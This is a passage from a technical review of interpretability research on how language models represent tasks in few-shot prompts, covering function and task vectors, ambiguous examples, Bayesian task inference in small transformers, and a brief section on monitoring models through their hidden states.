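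To find out what information the connections carry, Bakalova and colleagues fed the connections material from other prompts. Other correct country-capital pairs worked just as well at the aggregation step, so the model was not using the particular countries. Mismatched pairs, such as France with London, ruined performance on four of the five tasks. On the athletes task the model kept more than 90% of its accuracy, apparently because a list of athletes and sports identifies the task even when the pairings are wrong. That may be why randomising labels had so little effect on performance on some of the datasets Min and colleagues used. The contextualization step carries cruder information, mostly about what kind of thing the inputs and outputs are.

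### One prompt's vector as a weighted sum

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang, Bakalova and Hahn concentrate on the second step. They used six Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and prompts with three, five or ten examples. For each prompt they took the function vector $v$ from that prompt alone. They then blocked the last token's attention to everything except the query and one example, and extracted the vector $v_i$ that this example produced by itself. Finally they fitted the full vector as a weighted sum:

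$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights $w_i$ are the same for a whole batch of prompts, so they can't be tuned to individual prompts. For Gemma-2 2B, the fitted and real vectors had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. The mean $R^2$, the share of variation the fit explains, was at least 0.875.

Attention always takes weighted sums, but Wang and colleagues argue that this alone doesn't guarantee a good fit, because attention weights depend on the whole prompt. Hiding the other examples could have changed the weights in many ways, yet a single set of weights fits many prompts. In one control, scrambling the directions of the example vectors reduced the fit to about zero. In another, pairing each prompt with example vectors from a different prompt for the same task reduced the fit much less, and the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to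 0.85. So a good part of the fit comes from what all examples of a task have in common, and only the remainder depends on which examples are in the prompt.

When injected into prompts without examples, the weighted sum recovered most of the accuracy that the real function vector gave. In a smaller check with 20 examples, on two tasks and two models, it gave between 82% and 112% of the real vector's accuracy, although the fit was less close in some cases (the lowest $R^2$ was 0.69). *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had made much the same conjecture about the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, that each is a linear combination of the examples before it.

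### Prompts in which most examples fit two tasks

Adding vectors works well as long as they all represent the same task. The pair "let: let" fits both the past tense and plain copying, but "make: made" fits only the past tense. Bakalova and colleagues wrote ten-example prompts in which seven of the pairs were ambiguous, like "let: let". The intact model still gave the past tense 95% of the time. When the examples could not attend to one another, accuracy fell to 56%, and most of the wrong answers copied the query.

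A small invented case shows how this could happen, and how the model could avoid it. Give each example's vector two coordinates, the first for "past tense" and the second for "copy". Suppose that "let: let" and "put: put" each contribute (0.2, 0.8) and that "make: made" contributes (1, 0). If the order is let, make, put and the weights slightly favour the latest example, the sum is

$$0.3\,(0.2,\,0.8)+0.3\,(1,\,0)+0.4\,(0.2,\,0.8)=(0.44,\;0.56)$$

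Copying wins, so the query "take" gives "take". Now move most of the weight to the middle example:

$$0.15\,(0.2,\,0.8)+0.7\,(1,\,0)+0.15\,(0.2,\,0.8)=(0.76,\;0.24)$$

The answer becomes "took", although none of the three vectors has changed.

The fitted weights in Gemma-2 2B change in this way. Wang and colleagues built five ambiguous tasks, with roughly two ambiguous examples for each unambiguous one, and varied the positions of the unambiguous ones. In one set of five-example past-tense prompts, the second and fourth examples were unambiguous. Letting the examples attend to one another raised the weights of these two from 0.21 and 0.32 to 0.39 and 0.50, and lowered the weight of the last example, which was ambiguous, from 0.35 to about −0.01.

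Ambiguity also changes where the function-vector heads attend. On ordinary tasks with the examples isolated from one another, these heads mostly attend more to the latest examples. On ambiguous tasks, they attend more to the unambiguous examples, even when the examples are isolated, though the difference can then be very small. In ten-example past-tense prompts with three unambiguous examples, those three received 32% of the attention that went to examples, compared with 30% under an even split. Their share rose to 61% when the examples were not isolated.

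Wang and colleagues summarise the change with a normalised entropy:

$$\hat H=\frac{-\sum_i p_i\log p_i}{\log n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of attention on example $i$. The entropy is 1 when attention is evenly spread and 0 when it all goes to one example. These are the ten-example figures for Gemma-2 2B:

| Task | Ambiguous example | Unambiguous example | Entropy, isolated | Entropy, in contact |
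|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | let: let | make: made | 0.983 | 0.881 |
| Simplified to traditional Chinese | 堂: 堂 | 卫: 衛 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| English to French | menu: menu | soldier: soldat | 0.983 | 0.917 |
| Capitalisation | Jupiter: Jupiter | indigo: Indigo | 0.986 | 0.910 |
| English to Japanese | university: 大学 | onion: 玉ねぎ | 0.992 | 0.976 |

Entropy is not very sensitive here, so even a small drop can reflect a substantial shift in attention. If three of ten examples shared 61% of the attention equally and the other seven shared the rest, entropy would still be 0.91. On the ordinary tasks it stayed at about 0.99, and contact mainly moved some attention from later examples to earlier ones.

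In four of the five tasks, every ambiguous example repeats its input. In the Japanese task, the examples are ambiguous because the Japanese word is also correct Chinese. Some of the apparent preference for informative examples might therefore be a lower weight for repeated words, which would explain why the entropy hardly changed in the Japanese task, where no words are repeated. This can't be the whole explanation, since the fitted weights in that task did shift towards the unambiguous examples.

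Wang and colleagues traced the preference in isolated examples to their keys. They held the last token's attention query fixed and replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous examples in other prompts. The preference disappeared, and attention again depended mostly on position. Replacing the unambiguous examples' keys with keys from ambiguous examples had a similar effect. Bakalova and colleagues had earlier swapped keys between prompts on ordinary tasks and found almost no effect on accuracy. The results are compatible because every example in an ordinary task identifies the task about equally well, so swapping their keys changes little.

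### Where attention goes and what it collects

In an earlier study, Bakalova and colleagues used prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous. They changed what the last separator received from the three unambiguous examples by substituting keys and values from prompts with no ambiguous examples. Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements still showed the past tense clearly. Making the same kind of change to the seven ambiguous examples did not reduce accuracy. An unambiguous example evidently has to pick up something from its ambiguous neighbours. Because the test replaced keys and values together, it couldn't show whether the drop came from a change in how much attention the unambiguous examples received or in the information the separator received from them.

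Wang and colleagues separated the two. They ran each prompt once with the examples isolated and once with contact, then combined the attention queries and keys of one run with the values of the other. Queries and keys determine where attention goes, and values are what it collects. Let $F(a,b)$ be the accuracy from injecting the resulting function vector, with $a=1$ if the queries and keys come from the run with contact and $b=1$ if the values do. The contribution of better-directed attention is

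$$\phi_{QK}=\tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

and $\phi_V$, the contribution of the values, is the same with the roles exchanged. Suppose the accuracy is 40% with neither, 45% with only the values, 70% with only the queries and keys, and 80% with both. Then $\phi_{QK}$ is the average of 30 and 35 points, or 32.5, and $\phi_V$ is the average of 5 and 10, or 7.5. Together they make up the full gain of 40 points.

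The real experiment covered 270 combinations of model, task, number of examples and, for ambiguous tasks, placement. Wang and colleagues counted a contribution if it was at least five points:

| What contributed | Ordinary tasks | Ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention goes, only | 25 | 93 |
| Both | 12 | 53 |
| What attention collects, only | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 48 | 31 |
| Total | 90 | 180 |

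Passing information between examples often made little difference to the function vector on ordinary tasks, but it usually helped on ambiguous ones, nearly always by redirecting attention. Changes to the values helped less consistently and sometimes made the vector worse. They contributed in 22 of the 30 ambiguous settings for Gemma-2 9B, but in only three for Gemma-2 27B and one for Llama 3.1 8B. The role of attention probably explains the fall to 46%, since keys from a prompt without ambiguous examples may lack whatever makes an unambiguous example stand out among ambiguous ones.

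The attention query at the last token also has to match those keys, and on most of the ambiguous tasks the information it needs comes from the examples. When Wang and colleagues computed the attention query from a prompt with unrelated examples, attention shifted away from the unambiguous examples. Changing only the query word mainly reduced the total attention to examples, without changing which ones the heads attended to most, except in the capitalisation task, where the query word mattered more. In a looser, exploratory test, examples whose outputs repeated their inputs often produced an attention query that worked about as well as one from the real task. So the heads may not need precise information about the task to find the examples that identify it.

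### How models answer ambiguous prompts

Researchers measured how models respond to ambiguous examples before anyone looked for the mechanism. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced AmbiBench, a set of six classification tasks arranged in pairs. Every sentence has two features that could determine its label. For example, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human subject and an indoor location, and the label X could refer to either. As more labelled sentences are added, only one of the two features still predicts the labels. The benchmark compares people and models with a Bayesian oracle, which guesses until the examples show which feature determines the label and is always right afterwards.

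Across 20 examples, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, did better than the human participants, and the ordinary davinci model did worse. Every model fell well short of the oracle. Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned davinci on 272 prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to overtake it on the first eight examples. A control model, fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, did not improve. These models are long out of date, but the comparison suggests that practice with ambiguity helps a model in a way that ordinary classification practice does not.

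More recent models are still sensitive to which examples they get. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that models are more accurate with examples that identify the task than with the same number of ambiguous ones, and that the gap generally grows with the number of examples. A Bayesian learner would show the same pattern.

Examples can also contradict each other. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models several correct examples of a rule, such as addition, and one example that followed another rule, such as multiplication. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. Even seven correct examples did not fully offset one wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, 81% of the answers that became wrong on the arithmetic task followed the wrong example's rule. The middle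 layers encoded both rules, and a clear prediction emerged only in the late layers.

The wrong example clearly identifies a task, unlike "let: let", so a mechanism that gives more weight to clear examples would not filter it out and might even favour it. Jiao and colleagues did not test function-vector heads, so this connection is a guess, but one worth testing.

### When no example settles the task

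*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attribution methods, which score how much each part of a prompt contributed to the answer, can find the one example that settles an ambiguous task. In one task, most of the examples turned two letters into four, which could mean "add two letters" or "double the number of letters". A single example showed which rule applied by turning three letters into five, if the rule was to add, or six, if it was to double.

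The most direct method hides each example in turn and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. With Gemma-2 2B and ten examples, it ranked the decisive example first 92% of the time on the letter-adding task, but only 50–56% on the other four ambiguous tasks. Among the methods based on gradients (how steeply the answer's probability changes with each token), the simplest tended to do best. These methods generally worked less well on larger models. Attention weights mostly failed to identify the decisive example, but Ye and colleagues did not examine function-vector heads separately, and the preference for unambiguous examples might have been easier to see there.

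To understand the failures, Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example and found that Gemma-2 2B tended to favor one rule. In a task where the answer could be either the letter in a fixed position or the letter that differed from the rest, it followed the position rule about 98% of the time. Its defaults were similarly strong on two other tasks and weaker on the remaining two. When the default is the right rule, hiding the decisive example changes nothing, so the method gives that example no credit. Each rule was correct in half the prompts, so a strong default should lead to a score of about 50%. That matches three of the four poor results. The fourth is harder to explain because the default there was fairly weak. Ye and colleagues had also fine-tuned the models on each task, which may have shaped the defaults.

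A theorem in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* gives a different answer for a very simplified transformer with one layer, one attention head and two possible tasks. The best solution ignores ambiguous examples whenever an unambiguous one is present. If all the examples are ambiguous, its output is halfway between the two tasks' answers, a result that depends on the tasks being equally likely. A strong default to one task is closer to what Bayesian updating would give with an uneven prior. People have defaults too. In AmbiBench, participants who saw two examples that fitted both features, and an instruction with the category blanked out, still scored 100% when the intended feature was negation.

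Written instructions can leave a task ambiguous in the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on programming tasks with more than one reasonable reading. One task asks for the maximum value in a list that contains integers, decimals and strings. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number, while the tests expected the largest integer. On about 11% of the tasks in MBPP, a standard benchmark, a model's repeated attempts all behaved alike and all failed the tests. With descriptions that other researchers had rewritten to be less specific, this share could exceed 50%.

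Some of those failures are unavoidable, since a rewritten description may no longer include the requirements that the tests check. The agreement between attempts is a more serious problem, because several tools detect unclear instructions by sampling a few programs and checking whether they behave differently. If a model produces programs based on the same interpretation every time, these tools can't detect that the instructions are unclear.

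## How task vectors arise in small transformers trained from scratch

A model's defaults on ambiguous prompts presumably come from its training, but nobody can say what a model trained on much of the web should infer from three ambiguous examples. When researchers train a small transformer on invented data, they can calculate what an ideal Bayesian learner would infer after each token. A small model also trains in minutes on one graphics card, so they can quickly change the training data and retrain.

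### Dice, regression and Markov chains

Yan and colleagues mainly use three kinds of synthetic data. In the simplest, each task is a biased six-sided die. They choose its six probabilities at random, with every possible bias equally likely, and roll it 128 times. A transformer has to predict each roll from those before it. In the second kind, regression data, a task is a list of six weights $w$, and the sequence alternates between an input $x$ of six random numbers and an output $y=w\cdot x$ plus noise. In the third, a task is a Markov chain, a process in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. There are six symbols, so a six-by-six table of transition probabilities defines each chain.

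Only the regression data look like a few-shot prompt. A sequence of rolls has no separator or query, and each roll is both evidence about the task and something to predict. But in all three cases, earlier tokens matter only because they help identify the task. Once the model has identified the die or chain, the current token provides all the other information it needs.

Suppose the training data contain only three tasks. To get a task vector, Yan and colleagues take the hidden states at one layer, average them over many sequences from task $k$, and subtract the average over all three tasks:

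$$\theta_k=\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid \text{task }k]-\mu_t\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and $\mu_t$ is its average over all the tasks. The limit means that the states come from late in the sequence, when the evidence has settled which task it is. The result is close to the average hidden state that Todd and colleagues first tried, minus whatever all tasks have in common. If the model really has boiled the past down to the identity of the task, a late hidden state should be a simple sum:

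$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\theta_z+\nu_{s_t}$$

where $z$ is the true task and $\nu_{s_t}$ is a vector for the current token. Earlier on, when several tasks are still possible, the task part should be a mixture:

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t}$$

The coefficients $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one, so the mixture always lies in the triangle whose corners are the three task vectors. Yan and colleagues claim that $\beta_{t,k}$ approximately equals the Bayesian posterior probability of task $k$. The hidden state would then contain the probability of each task in a form that researchers can read and change.

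### Three dice

Take three invented dice. One is fair. One shows a six half the time and each other face 10% of the time, and one does the same for the number one. If face $a$ has come up $n_a$ times and has probability $p_{k,a}$ on die $k$, then with equal priors the posterior is

$$\alpha_{t,k}=\frac{\prod_a p_{k,a}^{\,n_a}}{\sum_{j}\prod_a p_{j,a}^{\,n_a}}$$

This is the Bayesian rule from the opening section, applied to dice:

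| Rolls so far | Fair | Six-heavy | One-heavy | Probability that the next roll is a six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 6, 2 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 6, 2, 6 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| 6, 2, 6, 6 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

At the start the three coefficients are equal, so the task vectors, which sum to zero, cancel out and the hidden state is at the centre of the triangle. After four rolls it should be $\mu_t+0.06\,\theta_{\text{fair}}+0.93\,\theta_{\text{six}}+0.01\,\theta_{\text{one}}+\nu_6$, close to the six-heavy corner. Along the way, the 2 moves it back a little towards the fair corner, since a 2 is more likely on the fair die than on either of the others.

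The trained models behave much like this. At the final position, the task and the current token together explain at least 91.6% of the variation among hidden states, and 97.5% in the dice model. The simple sum no longer fits the hidden states well in the last layers of the Markov model, apparently because the hidden state there is turning into a prediction of the next symbol. In a middle layer of that model, the coefficients predict the true posterior with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.16 when random vectors of the same length replace the task vectors.

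To test whether the later layers use the mixture, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the hidden state with randomly chosen mixtures and compared the output with the predictions of a Bayesian learner whose beliefs matched each mixture. They measured the gap with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The replacement reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.06 in the Markov model and from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice model. Swapping two of the Markov model's task vectors gave a gap of 0.14, so it matters which task each corner of the triangle represents, as well as which plane the corners lie in. The model seems to blend tasks, but steering the Markov model to the single most likely task still reduced the gap to 0.09, which is most of the improvement that the mixtures gave.

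### Tasks outside the training set

Now roll a fourth die that shows a one and a six 40% of the time each. A model that knows only the first three has no good answer. After 100 rolls with 40 ones and 40 sixes, it would be torn between the six-heavy and one-heavy dice and give a six a probability of 0.30. Two more sixes would push that up to 0.48. It would do better to forget the known dice and count. If every bias is equally likely, the best prediction is

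$$P(\text{next}=a)=\frac{n_a+1}{t+6}$$

which gives 0.39 after the same 100 rolls. Counting is Bayesian too, but its list of candidates contains every possible die instead of the three from training. It is task learning in the sense used earlier, while choosing among the three is task retrieval.

To see which of these a model does, Yan and colleagues trained models on three main tasks, which supplied 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which shared the other 10%. They then tested the models on newly drawn tasks. Models trained with few minor tasks mostly retrieved, while those trained with many came to behave like the counting rule, or its equivalent for regression and Markov chains. In the standard Markov model, the change came at about 150 minor tasks, compared with about 30 in a model a quarter as wide and nearly 400 in one four times as wide.

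Training on many minor tasks apparently leads a model to generalise because each task then has too few sequences for the model to memorise it, rather than because of the variety itself. When Yan and colleagues kept each minor task's share of the data fixed, the model went on retrieving even with 256 minor tasks, the most they could test.

The two modes also use different parts of the hidden state. In models trained with few minor tasks, the hidden states for new tasks stay largely within the plane of the three main task vectors. With many minor tasks, they end up almost at right angles to it. Chance could easily explain this, because two random planes in a space of 128 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. So Yan and colleagues identified the directions that matter most for predicting new Markov chains and tracked them through training. Early on, these directions overlapped the task-vector plane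 five to nine times as much as random ones would. The overlap fell to chance level while the model was learning to handle new chains, which suggests that training produced the separation.

They then suppressed each set of directions in the middle layers. In the table below, 100% means that the model lost everything it had gained from reading the context:

| Data | Task-vector directions suppressed: main tasks | Task-vector directions suppressed: new tasks | Orthogonal directions suppressed: main tasks | Orthogonal directions suppressed: new tasks |
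|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Some figures exceed 100% because Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, more than is needed to remove it. Subtracting along random directions orthogonal to the task vectors did almost no harm. The separation is less clean than it looks in the table. In the early layers of the Markov model, the directions from which the transition counts are easiest to read lie mostly inside the task-vector plane. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model records there which training tasks the new task resembles.

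They also prove that a model of this kind can't keep every new task close to its task vectors. The theorem covers tokens from a finite set, so it applies to dice and Markov chains but not to regression. It assumes that after a long context the hidden state settles on a value determined by the task and the current token, and that for tasks near some reference task these values stay within a bounded region. Small changes in the hidden state must also produce limited changes in the prediction (at most $L$ times as large), and the predictions must be within $\delta$ of the correct ones. Then for some nearby task the hidden state must be at least this far from the space that the task vectors span:

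$$\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star}-1}$$

Here $d_0$ is the number of independent ways in which the correct prediction can vary, $k_\star$ is the dimension of the task-vector space, and $c$ and $C$ are constants. The packing argument is that if predictions can vary in many directions, the necessary hidden states can't all fit near a space with few dimensions.

The theorem is of little use for the three dice. Six probabilities that add up to one can vary in five ways, and three task vectors span a plane, so $d_0/k_\star$ is only 2.5. The constant $C$ is the largest allowed distance between the hidden states, and at that ratio it always makes the bound negative. A sharper version in the appendix might still give a useful bound. Neither version explains the right angle, since both require only some distance from the task-vector space.

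### The circuit in a two-layer model

Yan and colleagues look only at hidden states and don't say how the model computes them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the computation in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains with ten symbols. When such a model retrieves a known chain, the first attention layer fetches the previous symbol, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector $\lambda$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current symbol $s_n$ to predict the next:

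$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. The model needs the first MLP's nonlinearity because averaging a linear encoding of the pairs would preserve only how often each symbol occurs, not which symbol follows which. When the model works from counts instead, the second attention layer acts as an induction head that averages over every match.

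Gibson and colleagues then took the task vector from a sequence from chain B and patched it into a run on a sequence from chain A. The model predicted the next symbol with B's transition probabilities, although its entire input came from A. This experiment is cleaner than the similar one by Hendel and colleagues because no attention layer comes after the patch, whereas in theirs later attention layers could still draw information from the examples. Gibson and colleagues also trained simple decoders on the task vectors. The results suggest that the vectors encode the posterior over the training chains rather than the transition probabilities themselves, which agrees with Yan and colleagues.

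Whether a model retrieves or counts depends partly on which method it learns first. With fewer than about 94 chains, models memorised first. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled this threshold, and telling the model which chain it was reading raised it tenfold. Above the threshold, models learned to count first, then switched to memorising if training continued for long enough. Gibson and colleagues estimate that beyond about 7,000 chains the switch would never happen, because the model couldn't store them all. They extrapolated that figure from how the delay before the switch grew with the number of chains.

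They also found that the task vector could support predictions for new chains in a stripped-down model with the same averaging step but no way to form an induction head. This required many training chains and a task vector of about 100 dimensions, enough for a ten-by-ten table. The result complicates the division between the two modes, because it shows that a working task vector doesn't prove the model is retrieving a task it has seen before.

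### Models trained to form a task vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with regression models. Each training prompt used newly drawn regression weights, so the same task hardly ever appeared twice. Yang, Lin and colleagues copied a hidden state from an example's output position into a prompt with only a placeholder token and a query. In a three-layer model, the mean squared error with the vector alone was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, so this one vector contained a good deal of information about an unfamiliar task.

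Small changes in the set-up weakened the vector or removed it. No task vector appeared when an extra token, like the arrow that Hendel and colleagues used, was placed between each input and output. Yang, Lin and colleagues suspect that a large language model summarises the task at the arrow because it has already learned what arrows mean, whereas the arrow is just padding to a newly trained model. The vectors were clearest in fairly shallow models and around the point where more examples stopped helping, which in some cases was the fourth example. With more layers or more examples, the information spread out. In an eight-layer model, a vector by itself did little better than guessing, but the model still learned well from examples in the prompt, which shows that a model can infer a task without forming a single usable vector for it.

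It is possible to train for one. Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),f(x_{i+1})\big)+\ell\big(M([z,x_{\text{test}}];\tau_i),f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual error on the next output given the prompt so far, $P_i$. The second is the error when the model gets only the placeholder $z$ and a separate query, with the hidden state $\tau_i$ from the $i$-th example patched in at a layer chosen in advance. The model can do well on this second term only if $\tau_i$ encodes the task. The eight-layer models trained with this loss did about as well with the vector as with the full set of examples, as long as the chosen layer was not one of the first.

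The added loss left ordinary in-context learning about as good as before and sometimes made it more robust. In one test, models had to infer a rule such as "multiply by 2 and add 1", and the rule changed at the sixth example. Models trained with the added loss adjusted much better. On artificial languages, they also coped better with wrong labels in the prompt. Some of this improvement could come from extra practice, since the added loss adds a question for every example.

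### Data for which no task vector exists

All these experiments use data in which a short summary of the past is enough. Yan and colleagues also tried data in which no short summary is enough. They took a balanced string of 20 brackets, like a longer version of (()()), and scattered the brackets, in order, through a sequence of random symbols. The string is the task, and there are 16,796 possible strings.

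The model evidently kept the whole history of brackets instead of summarising it as the number still open. That number left 58–84% of the variation in its hidden states unexplained, while the full string of brackets so far left only 2–4%. From the final layer, a simple classifier could tell apart all 35 possible openings of seven brackets with 98.6% accuracy. The hidden states never settled on a value fixed by the task and the last few tokens, so the definition of a task vector no longer made sense. Averaging over sequences would still produce a vector, but it wouldn't represent anything in particular.

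Long memory alone doesn't cause this. Yan and colleagues repeated their main tests on Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on up to ten previous symbols, and found the same geometry once they accounted for all the relevant symbols instead of only the latest. It is an open question which natural-language tasks are more like dice and which are more like brackets.

### How much carries over to large models

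Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 12 of the word tasks from Todd and colleagues. After one example, the mixing coefficients did not reliably indicate which of five candidate tasks was correct. After four examples, the largest coefficient belonged to the correct task at least 97% of the time. The task vectors explained the hidden states best in the middle layers, 41–71% of the way through the model, where others have also found task vectors easiest to extract.

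For comparison, Yan and colleagues made up unnatural tasks, such as spelling the answer backwards or repeating the input word twice. In 11 of the models, the hidden states for these tasks were nearly orthogonal to the space of the ordinary task vectors. In Gemma-3-4B they overlapped with that space, and so did the hidden states for ordinary prose. Gemma-3-4B was the only model in the set that also handles images, but Yan and colleagues don't try to explain the exception. This comparison is weaker than the one with dice because reversed and doubled words are not rare on the web, so the models may well have learned these tasks in training. A familiar task might also look just as orthogonal if its own vector was not among the 12.

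The idea that a hidden state holds a belief fits better with work on personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of how some character, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. They also injected a steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts. They model the belief in a persona $c$, as against its alternative $c'$, in terms of log-odds:

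$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

On this account, the examples $x$ add to the last term and the steering vector shifts the prior. Because the two add up, a small change in either can have a large effect on the probability when the log-odds are near zero. Raising the log-odds from −5 to −3 takes the probability from under 1% to about 5%, but the same increase from −1 to 1 takes it from 27% to 73%. The model's answers shifted suddenly in this way, and the fitted formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers. But Bigelow and colleagues had to assume that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas for an ideal learner each independent example would count equally on average.

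Yan and colleagues used some of the same personas but read the model's belief from its hidden state. As Llama read more statements by a psychopathic character, the coefficient on that persona's task vector rose from 0.33 with no statements to 0.50 after four, 0.73 after 64 and 0.95 after 128. The coefficient should be near 1 at 128 statements, because the task vectors are averages over prompts with that many statements. When they used yes-or-no questions instead, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.92 with the belief implied by the model's answers. When a prompt mixed statements from two personas, each persona's coefficient was almost proportional to its share of the statements. A running average of the statements would give the same result, so this doesn't show that the model is computing a posterior.

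The causal evidence in large models is narrower. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues showed that one vector can make a large model carry out a task, which matches the swap between Markov chains. But a patched hidden state includes everything the model represents at that position, including any orthogonal directions, so patching can't show whether the model retrieved the task or learned it. Yan and colleagues have not set the mixture to a chosen belief in a pretrained model, nor suppressed the orthogonal directions in one to see whether only performance on unfamiliar tasks drops. The evidence for the effect of data per task and the benefits of the added loss also comes from small models. Testing either in a large model would require retraining it with different data or a different loss.

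## Tasks that a single vector fails to represent

In the bracket experiments, no task vector existed because no short summary of the past was enough. The failure can be less obvious in ordinary language tasks. A vector extracted in the usual way contains information about the task, but patching it into a new prompt makes the model do the task badly or do only the first part. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell, Chan and Lampinen looked for such cases in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, two families of open models.

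### Which tokens carry a usable vector

Li and colleagues wrote prompts with up to 32 examples, each with an input after "Q:" and an answer after "A:". The formatting tokens are the same for every task. The researchers trained a linear classifier to identify which of 14 simple tasks a prompt showed from the hidden state at a formatting token. They also patched that hidden state onto the same token in a prompt without examples, to see whether the model would then do the task.

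Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifier was almost always right, whichever formatting token it used. But patching worked reliably only at the colon just before the answer. Accuracy stayed near zero on most tasks when patching at "Q", the colon after it, the line break or "A". The model seems to build a usable vector only when an answer is due, then rebuild it for the next answer.

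The classifier seems to use more than vocabulary, such as country names suggesting that a prompt is probably about capitals. It was also accurate on nine list tasks that all use the same kinds of words, such as choosing the last item or reversing the list. In the largest Gemma model, classifiers trained on the other formatting tokens also worked at the final colon, identifying list tasks 75–81% of the time, where chance is about 3%, and the remaining tasks every time. So the final colon has much the same label for the task as the other tokens, plus something that makes the model carry out the task.

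On 12 of the 14 tasks, the accuracy obtained with the vector from the final colon rose with more examples, roughly in step with the model's ordinary few-shot accuracy. The two exceptions were counting how many of three words are colours and how many are fruits. For "snake, gold, indigo", the colour count is "two". Gemma 3 got better at both tasks with more examples, but even with 32 examples the vector recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy at every model size.

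Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, a process that a single vector may not be able to trigger. The vectors did work for saying whether the colour is the first, second or third word in a list. That task also requires examining the whole list, but the model only has to find one word, whereas a count combines several findings. In Qwen3 the vectors also failed on two tasks that don't involve counting, English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words, so the failures depend on the model as well as the task.

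Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, even on easy tasks, and suspect that the cause is how the model normalises hidden states.

### Several answers from one vector

Some prompts combined different tasks. In one, the model must give the opposite of the first item and the maker of the second, so the answer to "opponent, iDisk" is "ally, Apple". Li and colleagues took a vector from the final colon of an eight-shot prompt, patched it in once and let the model write the whole answer. In every model, the vector worked well for the first subtask but was almost useless for the rest.

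Among tasks that apply one operation throughout, such as giving three antonyms or reversing a list, the vector's effect lasted to the end of the answer in some and faded after the first word in others.

The model apparently leaves later subtasks until it reaches the commas in the answer. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the hidden state at a comma with the state from the matching comma in an eight-shot prompt. The next item was then correct 20–46% of the time, depending on the model. When they used the vector from the colon instead, it was correct less than 0.5% of the time. Items after the next one were still almost always wrong, so each comma seems to cover about one subtask. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *One Task Vector is not Enough*.

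The comma states still worked less well than vectors for single tasks. Li and colleagues think that a subtask may be spread over the colon and the comma together. The colon vectors for antonyms alone and for antonyms followed by another task form separate, neighbouring clusters. The separation could reflect information about the later subtask, which would support this idea, or merely the different words in the prompts.

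### Reading a task from activations

These results matter for monitoring a model through its hidden states. A classifier reading the token "Q" could identify the task as "antonyms" with near certainty, even though the hidden state there can't make the model produce an antonym. Being able to decode the task at that token doesn't mean the model is using it. The vector at the final colon may drive only the first of several subtasks, so a monitor would need to keep reading hidden states as the model generates its answer.

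A vector can change the model's answers and still represent the wrong task. A small study on the forum LessWrong, *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check*, extracted function vectors from Llama-3.2-3B for moving a month forward by a fixed number of months, such as from March to June. Some of the prompts used only September to December as inputs, so the same few pairs kept recurring. The model could still do the task from these examples, including for months not among them. But when the vector replaced the examples, about 95% of the answers were a month next to the query month, whatever the intended shift.

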